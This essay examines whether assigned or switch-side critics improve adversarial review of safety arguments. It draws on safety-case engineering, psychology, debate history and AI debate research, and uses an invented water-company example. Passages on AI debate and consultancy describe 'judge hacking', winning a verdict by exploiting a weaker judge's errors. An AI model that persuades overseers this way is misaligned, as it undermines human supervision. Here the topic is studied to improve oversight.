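# Does Arguing Both Sides Improve Adversarial Critique of Safety Arguments?

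## What is being compared when a critic is assigned a side?

A safety argument uses reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write such arguments for nuclear reactors and aircraft, and AI developers have begun to write them for their models. The writers usually belong to the organisation that built the system and wants to use it, so someone else has to look for flaws. That person may be a colleague with real doubts, but often the organisation appoints a critic to attack the argument whatever they privately think of it. This may help the critic find flaws that a friendlier reader would miss, or it may mainly produce objections that are persuasive but unsound. The evidence comes from competitive debating, psychology experiments and debates between AI models, and these fields do not all compare the same things.

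### Safety cases and how they fail

In safety-critical industries, the argument takes the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say the safety case was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Interest in safety cases for advanced AI grew rapidly in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues also describe how the method goes wrong through what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the conclusion.

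*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these parts for an AI model. The template supports an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, even with no safeguards in place. The top-level claim, a broad one about cyberattacks, can't be tested directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims and tests the model on proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden string in a target computer system. The test scores are the evidence for the narrowest claims, and a series of inferences connects those claims to the broad one. Each inference needs its own support. For example, a poor score is evidence that the model lacks the real skill only if the tasks and test conditions resemble real attacks.

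Take an invented example on this pattern. A developer claims that its model gives a person without technical training no real help in breaking into a water company's control system. The evidence is that the model solved 4 of 40 security exercises, where a trainee analyst solves 12. The inference is that a model weaker than a trainee on the exercises cannot raise a novice to a trainee's level against a real target. Three flaws sit in this argument:

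- The testers gave the model no web browser and no means of running code, although customers will have both. The score of 4 is therefore too low. Goemans and colleagues call this underelicitation, a failure to draw out what the system can do.
- The developer chose the 40 exercises from a larger pool after a trial run and left out most of those the model had solved. Even a correctly measured score on such a set would reveal little about real targets.
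- An appendix describes a pilot study in which two untrained office workers, with the model's help, broke into a test copy of the control system.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. The missing tools are an undermining defeater because they cast doubt on the evidence. The hand-picked exercises are an undercutting defeater because the score could be accurate and the conclusion still not follow. The pilot study is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the claim is false. The vocabulary varies, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, uses "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the confidence required. A claim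 can also be too vague to test. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the Google DeepMind safety case left "severe harm" undefined.

### Bias in authors and critics

The developer's own staff might overlook such things because of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion one wants or has been set to defend. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call the writing of a safety case an example of it. The classic account is Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. On this account, people with a directional goal still need a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer, so they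 search memory for facts and rules that would support their conclusion. They give the conclusion up if they cannot build a justification, but if they succeed they feel objective, because they do not notice that the goal steered the search. A long technical document gives a motivated reader plenty of material for a justification, whichever conclusion they are motivated to reach.

Myside bias is the related tendency to find and credit arguments for one's own side more readily than arguments against it. It affects how people generate and judge evidence and how they test hypotheses. According to *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence, so an organisation cannot expect to avoid it by recruiting more intelligent critics.

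Psychologists usually define myside bias in terms of a person's prior opinions, but a critic who is assigned a side may have none. It is unclear whether an assigned side biases people as much as their own. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, consider the proposal that a directional goal distorts reasoning only to the extent that it involves a person's identity. If so, an assigned critic should reason with less bias than a committed one. They also cite evidence of motivated reasoning in abstract tasks where nothing personal is at stake, which would suggest that assignment alone can bias a critic.

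### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is authentic dissent, in which the critic holds the dissenting view. Its advantage is that the objection has already convinced one person who looked at the case. But this arrangement depends on such a person existing and speaking up, and they have myside bias like anyone else.

Assigned advocacy means arguing for a position that someone else has chosen, whatever one believes. A devil's advocate is a person appointed to argue against a group's favoured view. In safety work, the assignment may produce a counter-case, a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend something close to this, which they call the "dialectical method". The developers make the strongest case they can, then colleagues from outside the team, and later outside organisations, examine it with the opposite goal. Barrett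 and colleagues accept that the challengers will also be biased. They expect the two biases to cancel, or at least to correct each other substantially, as those of a defence lawyer and a prosecutor do.

Opposite errors cancel less automatically than the comparison suggests. They cancel when someone averages two numbers, but critics produce lists of objections, and a false complaint about a sound test doesn't correct an inflated claim elsewhere in the document. Someone still has to sort the real flaws from the rest, as a judge or jury does in court.

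In switch-side debate, the same person argues for a proposition in some rounds and against it in others. The speaker still argues an assigned side in each speech but has to build both cases across rounds, so any benefit may appear in their later judgement instead of in any one critique. A study that finds such a benefit does not show that a critic who only attacks will gain it too.

In AI debate, two AI models are usually assigned opposing answers to argue before a judge who knows less or is less able. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them wins. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI model argues for one answer before the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline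 in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used both people and a model as experts, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

The remaining critic is told to report only what seems true. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) built an AI version in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic then chooses whether to agree with it. They describe this critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. In Kunda's terms, it has an accuracy goal. In the experiments with people that Kunda reviewed, a demand for accuracy reduced bias when it came before they saw the information but had no effect when it came afterwards. It did not reduce some biases at all, and in one study it made judgements worse.

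Comparisons between these arrangements can easily change more than the arrangement itself. Elasky and colleagues point out that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse, so part of debate's apparent advantage may come from that handicap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that most debate experiments treat a debater with the wrong answer as a liar, although the model may believe that answer and argue for it sincerely.

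### Four ways to score a critic

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that identify real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic identifies. Calculating recall requires knowing how many flaws there are, so experimenters often plant them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated whether each critique caught the known bug. They rated invented bugs and nitpicks separately. The separation matters because a model could raise its score for catching bugs by writing a long critique that covered many points.

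The same trade-off complicates any test of assigned criticism. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) changed only the instructions given to OpenAI's automatic code reviewer. It caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms when told to share as many findings as possible than when told to output only critical issues. Telling a critic to attack may have the same effect. If a devil's advocate finds more flaws but also makes more bad objections, the role may only have made the critic more willing to object. Better criticism would find more real flaws with the same number of objections.

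Neither measure accounts for how much a flaw matters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that every recorded defeater carry a rationale and a severity rating, partly to address superficial defeaters. A flaw's severity depends on where it is in the argument. If every component must hold, serious doubt about any one of them is enough to defeat the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven such components. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components fail independently (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

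The last outcome is the effect on the judge, and it is the only one that winning a debate measures. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by log₂ *p*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 80% for one debater's answer, that debater scores −0.32 and the opponent scores −2.32, whichever of them is right. Only the judge's own score took the correct answer into account. Carro and colleagues could calculate win rates (how often the judge picks a debater's answer) even for moral dilemmas that have no agreed solution.

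Irving and colleagues' central hypothesis is that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is supposed to connect winning with being right, though they present it as an empirical question. Even if it holds, a win is a poor guide to recall, because good play in their game follows a single line of argument, and a player who switches to another concedes. One decisive flaw wins the round, so the winner has no reason to mention any others.

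### Three critics of one argument

Three hypothetical critics review the water company argument. Critic A raises three objections and identifies two of the three real flaws, the missing tools and the hand-picked exercises, so precision and recall are both 67%. Critic B raises the same three objections and seven more, one of which identifies the remaining flaw, the pilot study, so precision is 30% and recall is 100%. Critic C confidently makes four false claims, including that the testers miscounted the score and that the trainee had help. The judge is impressed by Critic C and rejects the safety argument.

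Suppose that checking an objection takes one day and always settles it, and that every missed flaw does the same amount of damage, also measured in days.

| | Objections to check | Flaws missed | Total cost if a miss costs 5 days | Total cost if a miss costs 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0 | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| Critic A | 3 | 1 | 8 | 23 |
| Critic B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Critic C | 4 | 3 | 19 | 64 |

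A is better if a missed flaw loses less than seven days, and B is better if it loses more. The threshold is seven because B's seven extra objections contain one real flaw. False alarms may also do further harm, for instance when a developer rewrites a sound test or stops reading the reviews. Trębacz and colleagues include this harm in their rule for when a finding is worth reporting, which takes the chance that the finding is correct times the loss it prevents, then subtracts the effort of checking it and the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes another half a day, B's six additional ones add three days, and the threshold rises to ten.

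The severity of a missed flaw can reverse the choice. A missed the pilot study, which is direct evidence that the model helps novices break in. If the developer releases the model on the strength of the argument, that miss could do far more harm than the loss of ten days. If A had caught the pilot study and missed the lack of a web browser instead, its precision and recall would be the same, but it might well be the better choice. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction between uses. Automatic checks during a model's training can be over-sensitive, whereas a reviewer whose output people have to read must limit false alarms or they will stop using it.

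C is worse than having no critic at all, yet a judge who listened to C reached the right verdict because the argument was unsound. Judged by the verdict alone, C did as well as B. But the developer can now answer four baseless complaints and resubmit the argument with all three flaws intact. C's objections might also have led the judge to reject a sound argument just as easily. This is judge hacking, winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, and an experiment that uses only flawed arguments cannot detect it. Elasky and colleagues guard against part of the problem by including correct solutions as well as incorrect ones, and by scoring the critic's stance separately from the judge's verdict. However, their critic's stance is a single agree or disagree, so someone has to check each objection to tell B from C on a flawed argument.

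## Why do debate teachers make students argue both sides, and who objects?

American debate teachers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether students should have to defend positions they do not hold. Many of their reasons concern the speaker's character, such as whether the practice makes students more tolerant or teaches them to say anything. Schools have to care about those effects, but a developer who wants a safety argument tested needs to know whether readers learn more from an assigned critique and whether it exposes errors. Only some of the teachers' arguments are relevant to those questions.

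### How a switch-side tournament works

A debate tournament starts from a resolution, usually a sentence proposing some policy. The affirmative team defends it and the negative team opposes it. *Debating Conviction*, by Greene and Hicks, describes the usual arrangement, in which each team argues each side in half of its preliminary rounds. Some tournaments let debaters keep one side throughout, but that format runs smoothly only when there are as many affirmative teams as negative ones.

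In American policy debate, students research one broad topic for a whole season. Steiner and Panetta defend this format in *Policy Debate Training* and point out that the negative team need not reject the affirmative's goal. If the resolution is to legalise recreational drugs, the negative team may offer a counterplan, a supposedly better way to legalise them. This probably makes for better policy analysis, but it makes debate less like a safety review, because a team can win with a rival proposal without finding a mistake in the other side's reasoning.

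After the speeches, the judge votes for the team that debated better, whether or not the resolution is true, so the side defending a resolution can win in one room and lose in the next. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, observed in 1956 that the better cause often loses because its opponents are better prepared, speak more fluently, or happen to have the last word. Steiner and Panetta add that a team that fails to answer all its opponents' claims is likely to lose. This teaches students to listen, but it also encourages them to raise many objections, since even an unsound one takes time to answer. A critic trained this way might find most of the real flaws in an argument but also raise many objections that are wrong.

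### Conviction and the China resolution

The controversy grew out of the 1954–55 season, when the national resolution was that the United States should diplomatically recognise the communist government of China. Greene and Hicks recount that the military academies at West Point and Annapolis, a group of teachers' colleges and some schools in Virginia refused to debate it. Some critics feared that speaking for the resolution would make students more open to communist propaganda. The academies worried about cadets in uniform opposing American foreign policy. At least one director of debate avoided the affirmative side in case investigators took the students for communist sympathisers. The organisers kept the topic, and its defenders mostly appealed to free speech. The ethics of arguing both sides received little attention then.

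Richard Murphy's *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* made ethics central to the dispute in 1957. He argued that debate is a form of public speaking, in which a public statement is a public commitment, so a speaker who advocates something without believing it breaks a basic norm. In his view, tournaments made matters worse by requiring students to do this. A student with a firm view on China had to argue against it in half the rounds or stay out of the competition.

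This is mainly an argument about the speaker's character, but part of it concerns the audience. Listeners often take a sincere assertion as some evidence that the speaker has considered the matter and found the claim true. They lose that evidence if the speaker would have said the opposite under a different assignment. Disclosure deals with the risk of deception, because everyone at a tournament knows the sides were assigned, and a safety reviewer can likewise label a report as an assigned critique. But the critic's support for an objection is still little evidence that it is true, so the reader has to judge the objection on its content.

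Douglas Ehninger replied in 1958, in *The Debate about Debating*, that debate is a method of inquiry. If he is right, Murphy's norm does not apply, because a debater is helping to test a proposition instead of announcing a belief. This defence is more useful here than an appeal to free speech because it directly concerns the detection of error. It also assumes that two opposed cases expose mistakes a single investigator would miss. Tournament results cannot confirm this, since the judge compares the teams' performances and nobody checks afterwards which objections were correct.

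Dennis Day took the argument further in 1966, in *The Ethics of Democratic Debate*. He argued that a democracy needs a full hearing of every side before it decides, but unpopular positions often lack able speakers, so people should be willing to present such positions forcefully even when they disagree with them. Greene and Hicks emphasise Day's further claim that too much conviction threatened democracy more than too little. Students who argued against their own beliefs would learn to express other people's, and would shift their commitment from a particular policy to debate as a way of making decisions.

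Unlike the argument about curing fanaticism, which concerns the debater's character, the argument that weak positions need able defenders concerns what the audience hears. It applies quite well to safety reviews. Shortly before a launch, the claim that the system is not safe enough may be the weak position inside the company, and the engineers best able to argue it may be the ones who built the system. By Day's reasoning, the company should assign one of them to attack the safety argument, whatever that engineer privately thinks. But Day wanted weak positions to get a strong hearing, while a safety reviewer also has to find out whether they are right.

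### Later defences and criticisms

Star Muir renewed the defence of switch-side debate in 1993, in *A Defense of the Ethics of Contemporary Debate*. Steiner and Panetta summarise Muir as saying that it involves understanding and mobilising arguments as well as speaking persuasively, and that debaters should prepare the best case they can with the facts available. The last condition matters for critique because an advocate who accepts it can select and emphasise facts, but cannot claim that the testers miscounted a score when they did not.

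In a 2019 opinion article in the *New York Times*, Jonathan Ellis and Francesca Hovagimian objected that school debate rewards biased reasoning and encourages students to pounce on whatever an opponent says. Steiner and Panetta answer that students who know they will soon have to argue the other side have a reason to understand it. They say a student who only ever argued one side would come to identify with it and see the other merely as something to discredit. Experiments would have to show whether switching sides has this effect, but their reply applies only when people do switch. If a company permanently assigns someone to attack its safety arguments, it creates the one-sided role that Steiner and Panetta warn about.

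Greene and Hicks reopened the historical question in 2005 with *Lost Convictions*, which argued that Cold War liberals had used debate to present free speech as proof of American exceptionalism. They also compared the detachment that debaters learn to the impartiality claimed by a professional "knowledge class". Eric English and colleagues replied in 2007, in *Debate as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, that debating both sides helps people give up "us versus them" thinking and counters fundamentalism. They suggested that keeping the China topic may even have helped restrain McCarthyism. Greene and Hicks found this history too heroic and objected that it equates conviction with fundamentalism. They also denied having argued that debaters should speak only from their own beliefs.

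Teams later quoted *Lost Convictions* in tournament rounds as an argument against switching sides, according to *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on a debate website that offers material for a response. Other critics focused on race. Greene and Hicks report Lawrence Grandpre's objection that debate turns black suffering into a reason for or against some proposal, so that white students can even use black radical thought to defeat black opponents. Teams raising such objections also asked whether a slavery topic would require them to argue that slavery was good. *The Project and Switch Side Debate* answers that switching sides means more than arguing both sides of a good-or-bad question, since an issue may have more than two sides.

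Most of these objections concern how debate affects its participants and society, and a critique could be accurate even if all the political objections were correct. But Grandpre's complaint suggests a practical problem. People who live with a risk may know things that an assigned advocate cannot know. In the water company example, a plant operator might notice that the test system lacked an obvious route of attack, while a professional critic working from the document would miss it.

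### Mill on hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill had addressed the choice between sincere and assigned opponents a century earlier, in *On Liberty* (1859). He claimed that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. In his view, if they cannot refute the opposing reasons, or do not know what those reasons are, they have no good ground for preferring either opinion. He also claimed that people need to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not only from their own teachers, who state the arguments in their own way and supply refutations.

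The claim about knowing the opposing case supports assigned advocacy. Mill's example is Cicero, who reportedly studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. Cicero did this to win in court and didn't need to believe the other side. But the knowledge goes to whoever does the studying, so the claim is a better argument for having the people who wrote a safety case also write the case against it than for giving that job to a separate critic.

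Mill thought that people who believe an opinion present it in its most plausible and persuasive form. A teacher who rejects the opinion is unlikely to do this, which counts against assigned advocacy. An internal critic can easily resemble Mill's teacher. If the critic expects the safety argument to succeed, they may think of the objections that the company already knows how to answer. Managers then become more confident in the argument because it has survived several challenges, although nobody has raised the objection that a real doubter would have started with.

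Mill's position is roughly that a sincere opponent is best, but an appointed one is much better than none. Where an important truth has no opponents, he thought people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V set up a process in 1587 in which a church lawyer argued against each proposed saint.

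This ranking holds less clearly for a technical document. Mill was thinking mostly of religion, morals and politics, where believers in a rejected opinion may have spent generations working out its defence. Nobody has had that long to work out the case against a safety argument finished last month. A sincere doubter may still have an advantage, but it would have to come from particular knowledge, such as having watched the tests go badly. An assigned critic could learn much of the same from the test logs.

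### When an adversarial role helps inquiry

Philosophers of argument have asked more generally whether people reason better as opponents. Janice Moulton argued in 1983 that philosophy had adopted an adversarial method as its model of good reasoning. Stevens and Casey report one of Moulton's objections, that the method is tied to masculine styles of reasoning and so excludes women. If a review process drives away some of the people who could find flaws, the remaining reviewers will find fewer of them.

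Trudy Govier responded in 1999 by separating hostility from opposition. She called rudeness, animosity and failure to listen "ancillary" adversariality, which arguers can do without. "Minimal" adversariality is the opposition involved in arguing for a claim, which implies that anyone who rejects it is mistaken. In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, Govier (2021) accepted that there were flaws in the defence of the claim that all arguments are at least minimally adversarial. An argument might not be adversarial if, for example, several people pool reasons on a question before any of them has taken a position.

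Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, draw a distinction between adversarial attitude, stance and function that is more useful for organising a review. Someone with an adversarial attitude argues to win. An adversarial stance is a role that directs a person to look for reasons on one chosen side, and a person can take it while still wanting everyone to reach the right answer. The adversarial function is raising objections, which requires neither the attitude nor the stance. For example, a colleague performs it by noticing that the model had no web browser in the tests and suggesting rerunning them with one. The philosophers Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby would let any participant take on such tasks at any time.

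Stevens and Cohen argue that myside bias is a reason to appoint an opponent even if objections do not require one. They cite research suggesting that people are much better at recognising a good objection when someone else presents it than at anticipating it themselves. They also think that people reason harder when they expect a challenge from someone looking for mistakes. This would give assigned criticism a benefit that neither precision nor recall measures. An author who expects an attack may rerun a faulty test before the critic sees the document, which would leave the critic fewer flaws to find.

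Stevens and Cohen are much less optimistic about the people who fill the role. Even a recruited devil's advocate with no stake in the question tends to identify with the assigned position, because losing the argument means losing face. The advocate may then keep raising objections that are no longer useful, or construct persuasive fallacies. An advocate who cares too little offers only token resistance, which falsely reassures the author. Stevens and Cohen's ideal critic, the "angelic devil's advocate", would attack the argument energetically, want only to improve it, and stop when the attack no longer helped. They doubt that people can play this part reliably.

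They also doubt that procedural rules will make up for the wrong attitude. They give the example of lawyers who exploit the legal requirement to disclose evidence by sending the other side so much paperwork that its client cannot afford to have anyone read it. A developer could do the same to an outside reviewer. Appointing a critic therefore guarantees little unless the critic also has the time and access to do the work.

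Other objections to devil's advocates concern trust. Callard, in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, recalls persuading a university class in 1993 to ban comments that students did not believe, on the ground that conversation depends on sincerity. Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, write that academics usually presume devil's advocacy is beneficial, but that it is notorious elsewhere. In ordinary conversation, devil's advocates usually appoint themselves, and listeners may suspect that they hold the view they claim to be trying out. Listeners have less reason for suspicion in a formal review if the organisation openly appoints the advocate.

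### Yudkowsky's objection

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different kind of objection in his June 2008 blog post *Against Devil's Advocacy*. As a child, he tried to think of an argument that there was a chocolate cake in the asteroid belt, and immediately thought that a time-travelling prankster might put it there. The lesson was that a clever mind can invent arguments for anything. The blog post *Rationalizing Versus Reasoning* (2008) quotes the conclusion that real thinking can force a person into an answer they dislike, whereas fake thinking can be used to argue for any answer.

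In a safety review, an objection from a critic ordered to attack is weak evidence that the argument is unsound. Suppose that 30% of safety arguments are unsound, and that this critic produces a serious-sounding objection to 95% of the unsound ones and 90% of the sound ones. A manager who learns only that the critic objected should raise the probability that the argument is unsound from 30% to about 31%. If another critic speaks up only when convinced, and objects to 60% of unsound arguments and 10% of sound ones, an objection from that critic raises the probability to 72%. These figures are invented, but an objection is weak evidence whenever it comes from an advocate who objects to nearly everything.

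The critic's sincerity stops mattering once the manager can check what the critic said. If the assigned critic in the water company example points to the pilot study, anyone can read it in the appendix. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest when the judge cannot check the critic's claim and has to rely on the fact that someone made it, or on how convincing it sounds.

Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. The exercise may help students who have never thought to look for arguments on both sides. Policy questions also differ from factual ones, because a single action has many consequences and there can be strong arguments for and against it. On this view, it makes more sense to have someone argue against releasing a model than to have someone argue that the model helps novices break into control systems, a claim that is either true or false. The distinction seems too sharp for a safety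 case, because there can be real evidence on both sides of a factual question that is still open, as in the water company example.

Yudkowsky's advice for positions he could not argue effectively was to find someone who really believed them, which is close to Mill's advice. Readers challenged this in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Devil's Advocacy*, a later discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong. One asked how a person could know they had no effective argument for a position until they had honestly tried to make one. Another, a mathematician, described a way of working from a rejected position without inventing support for it. To disprove a statement, the mathematician assumes it is true and looks for a consequence that contradicts something already known. If none appears, the statement becomes slightly more likely to be true.

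A safety critic could work in a similar way. The critic would assume that the model helps novices, rather than collect reasons to think so, and ask what the developer's records should then contain. There should be trials in which untrained people did better with the model than without it, and the critic can look for them. If a thorough search finds none, confidence in the safety argument should rise a little, which is a result the developer can never get from a critic whose only task is to produce objections.

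## Does debating both sides make students better critics?

Defenders of switch-side debate expect it to make students better at judging arguments. Education researchers have found that debaters improve on several tests. But most of their studies compare students who debate with students who don't, and debaters also do a lot of research, get coaching and practise speaking. Any of these, rather than switching sides, could explain the improvement.

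### Do debaters think more critically?

A 1999 meta-analysis by Allen, Berkowitz, Hunt and Louden pooled earlier studies on whether training in public communication, including competitive speech and debate, improves critical thinking. The correlation between training and critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that followed students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared different students at one time. Competitive speech and debate had the largest effect.

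Allen and colleagues describe this as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability, which makes the effect sound much larger than it is. Under a standard method for converting correlations into percentages, a correlation of 0.18 means that about 59% of students would score above the midpoint after training, compared with 41% before it, and 59 is 44% more than 41. Training accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores (0.18² ≈ 0.03).

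Critical thinking tests also differ from a critic's work. The Watson-Glaser test, a common choice in this research, is multiple choice. In one part, the test-taker reads a question and marks several arguments about it as strong or weak. Someone who does well can recognise a weak argument when shown one. A safety reviewer has the harder task of finding flaws that nothing in the document draws attention to, such as the testers never giving the model a web browser. The score doesn't measure how many flaws a person would find without help, or how many false ones they would raise.

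The best evidence from schools comes from Boston, where Schueler and Larned (2023), in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, studied 3,515 students who joined a debate team at some point over ten school years. These students chose to join, and they already had better reading scores and attendance than classmates who never did, so Schueler and Larned compared each student's scores in years with and without debate. Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the debate years, which they equate to about two-thirds of a year's learning.

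This design controls for stable differences between students, such as family background, but not for changes within a student. A teenager who becomes interested in politics may join the debate team and start reading more in the same year, and would then have improved somewhat even without debating. In Education Next's *Resolved*, an article about the study, Schueler and Larned point out that maths scores hardly moved. This is evidence against a general rise in motivation, but not against a new interest in reading.

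They also take the pattern of gains as a sign of better critical thinking. Debaters gained 0.10 standard deviations on questions about comprehension and analysis, such as finding the evidence for a claim, and 0.06 on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. The difference fits that interpretation but is small. Students who started in the bottom quarter for reading gained 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the strongest readers. Professional reviewers already read well, so their gain would probably be closer to the smaller figure, if the benefit carries over to their work at all.

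Debaters were also more likely than similar students at schools without debate teams to finish high school (80% against 68%) and to enrol in college (53% against 41%). Schueler and Larned accept that self-selection may explain some or all of these differences.

A trial with compulsory debating would avoid this problem. Fiala (2017), in *Academic Debate*, registered one that used coin flips to decide which high school classes would get four debate workshops over a year, with extra exercises from their teachers. The final sample was 650 students in 30 classes, half of them treated. The outcomes included the logical, argumentative and verbal sections of a Czech standardised exam and a test of spotting fake news. Fiala also expected debating both sides to make students more open-minded. The trial finished collecting data in 2019, but its registry entry lists no results. Fiala calculated that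 the planned trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 standard deviations or more, which is more than three times the Boston reading gain, so a disappointing result would have been hard to interpret.

*The effects of in class debates on argumentation skills*, a study of second-language teaching, reports that debate instruction improved several aspects of students' written and spoken arguments. Measuring arguments comes closer to measuring criticism than a reading exam does, but a student can learn to build a better argument without getting better at finding mistakes in someone else's.

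### Arguing one's own side or the other

Budesheim and Lundquist (1999) came closer to isolating the effect of which side a student argues. They ran debates in three college courses and randomly assigned students to argue for or against their current opinion, while others watched. Students who defended their own opinion showed biased assimilation, meaning they took in the evidence selectively and came to hold that opinion more strongly. Arguing against one's own opinion reduced this tendency.

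The result supports giving people a side they disagree with, but it is not a test of switch-side debate, because it compared people who each argued only one side. It also concerns what students believed afterwards, not how well they argued. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 participants, mostly students, defended either their own position or the opposite one, in writing or in an online debate. Defending the opposite position moved people towards it by 0.91 standard deviations in writing and 0.51 in debate, and some of this shift remained weeks later. Other participants judged who had argued best, but the winners' attitudes had changed no more than the losers' had. A study that measures only attitudes is therefore little help in identifying who would make a good critic.

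A larger experiment found the reverse of the usual result. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 American adults, most of whom argued about a political issue with a chatbot that took the opposite side. People who argued for their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against it.

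This is probably because the chatbot supplied the opposing arguments. People who defended their own view heard a good case against it, while people who attacked their own view heard the chatbot defend what they already believed. Assigning someone a side therefore also determines which arguments they hear. An engineer who attacks their own safety argument while a colleague defends it may learn from building the attack, but will also hear the familiar reassurances again.

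None of these studies compares people who switch sides with people who always argue the same side. A suitable trial would assign students to practice only attacking arguments, only defending them, or both, for the same total hours. Everyone would then review an unfamiliar argument with planted flaws, and the researchers would count the flaws found and the false objections. Students who switch might well do worse than those who only attack, because they would spend half as much time attacking, and what they learn from defending would have to make up for the lost practice.

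### Teaching students to use unwelcome evidence

Some programmes teach argument through long practice in dialogue instead of tournaments. The best known is a three-year middle school course that Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell described in 2011. Students who shared a view prepared together, then argued in pairs by text chat with pairs who disagreed. They could reread the transcript afterwards and look for better replies. To measure progress, Kuhn and Crowell had students write essays on a topic the course had not covered, and checked whether each argument only supported the student's own side, addressed the other side, or weighed the two together. Students on the course came to address the other side more than a comparison group did.

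Unlike a reading exam, this measure shows whether a student deals with inconvenient reasons at all. It can still be hard to tell whether a student ignored a fact or never knew it. To address this, Iordanou and Kuhn gave everyone in a later experiment the same written information, balanced so that it could support or weaken either position.

Long practice may not be the most important part. *Learning by Arguing* tested one version with nine sessions over five weeks and another with six hours over two days, and both worked. A prompt to consider evidence that didn't fit a favoured position produced the greatest gain in handling such evidence. A company could add a similar prompt to its review instructions without assigning anyone a side.

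### Arguing to persuade or to agree

The goal of a discussion matters as well as the side a student argues. Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert (2009), in *Deliberation versus Dispute*, tested this with about 100 seventh-graders near Tarragona, Spain, over eight science lessons on energy and climate change. They paired students who disagreed about a question such as whether to build a nuclear plant. In some pairs, each student had to persuade the other, while the remaining pairs had to reach agreement. A control group spent the same time on the material without dialogue. All the students then wrote an essay recommending an energy plan, in which they were told to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of each energy source.

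The agreement group wrote the best essays, averaging 4.5 out of 10 for argument quality, compared with 2.9 for the persuasion group and 1.9 for the control group. The difference between the two dialogue groups was moderate (*r* = 0.30). Some of the individual criteria are more informative than the total:

| Share of final essays that did this | Persuasion goal | Agreement goal | No dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
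| Admitted limits of the student's own proposal | 39% | 65% | 29% |
| Named a flaw in an option the student rejected | 39% | 53% | 11% |
| Used information from outside the lessons | 6% | 18% | 0% |

The goal of reaching agreement led more students to use evidence against their own side. It made less difference to how often they criticised the options they had rejected. Both dialogue groups did that far more often than the control group, and the gap between the two could easily be chance. So arguing with an opponent may help people criticise a position they dislike whatever the goal, while an agreement goal may mainly help them criticise their own. If so, an agreement goal matters more for people writing a safety argument than for its critics.

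The criticism in these essays was quite basic, though. An essay got the same credit for one flaw as for five, and very few students went beyond the lessons. They recalled known disadvantages of nuclear or wind power, which is easier than discovering that a developer has left most of the solved exercises out of a test.

The transcripts suggest how a persuasion goal hinders students. Pairs who were trying to persuade each other made more than twice as many assertions without a reason, such as "I'm right" or "that's not true", than pairs who were trying to agree. Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues report in *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse* that the agreement group scored higher on five of the six argument structures that included a rebuttal. The group sizes match those of the 2009 study, so this is probably another analysis of the same students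 and not a replication.

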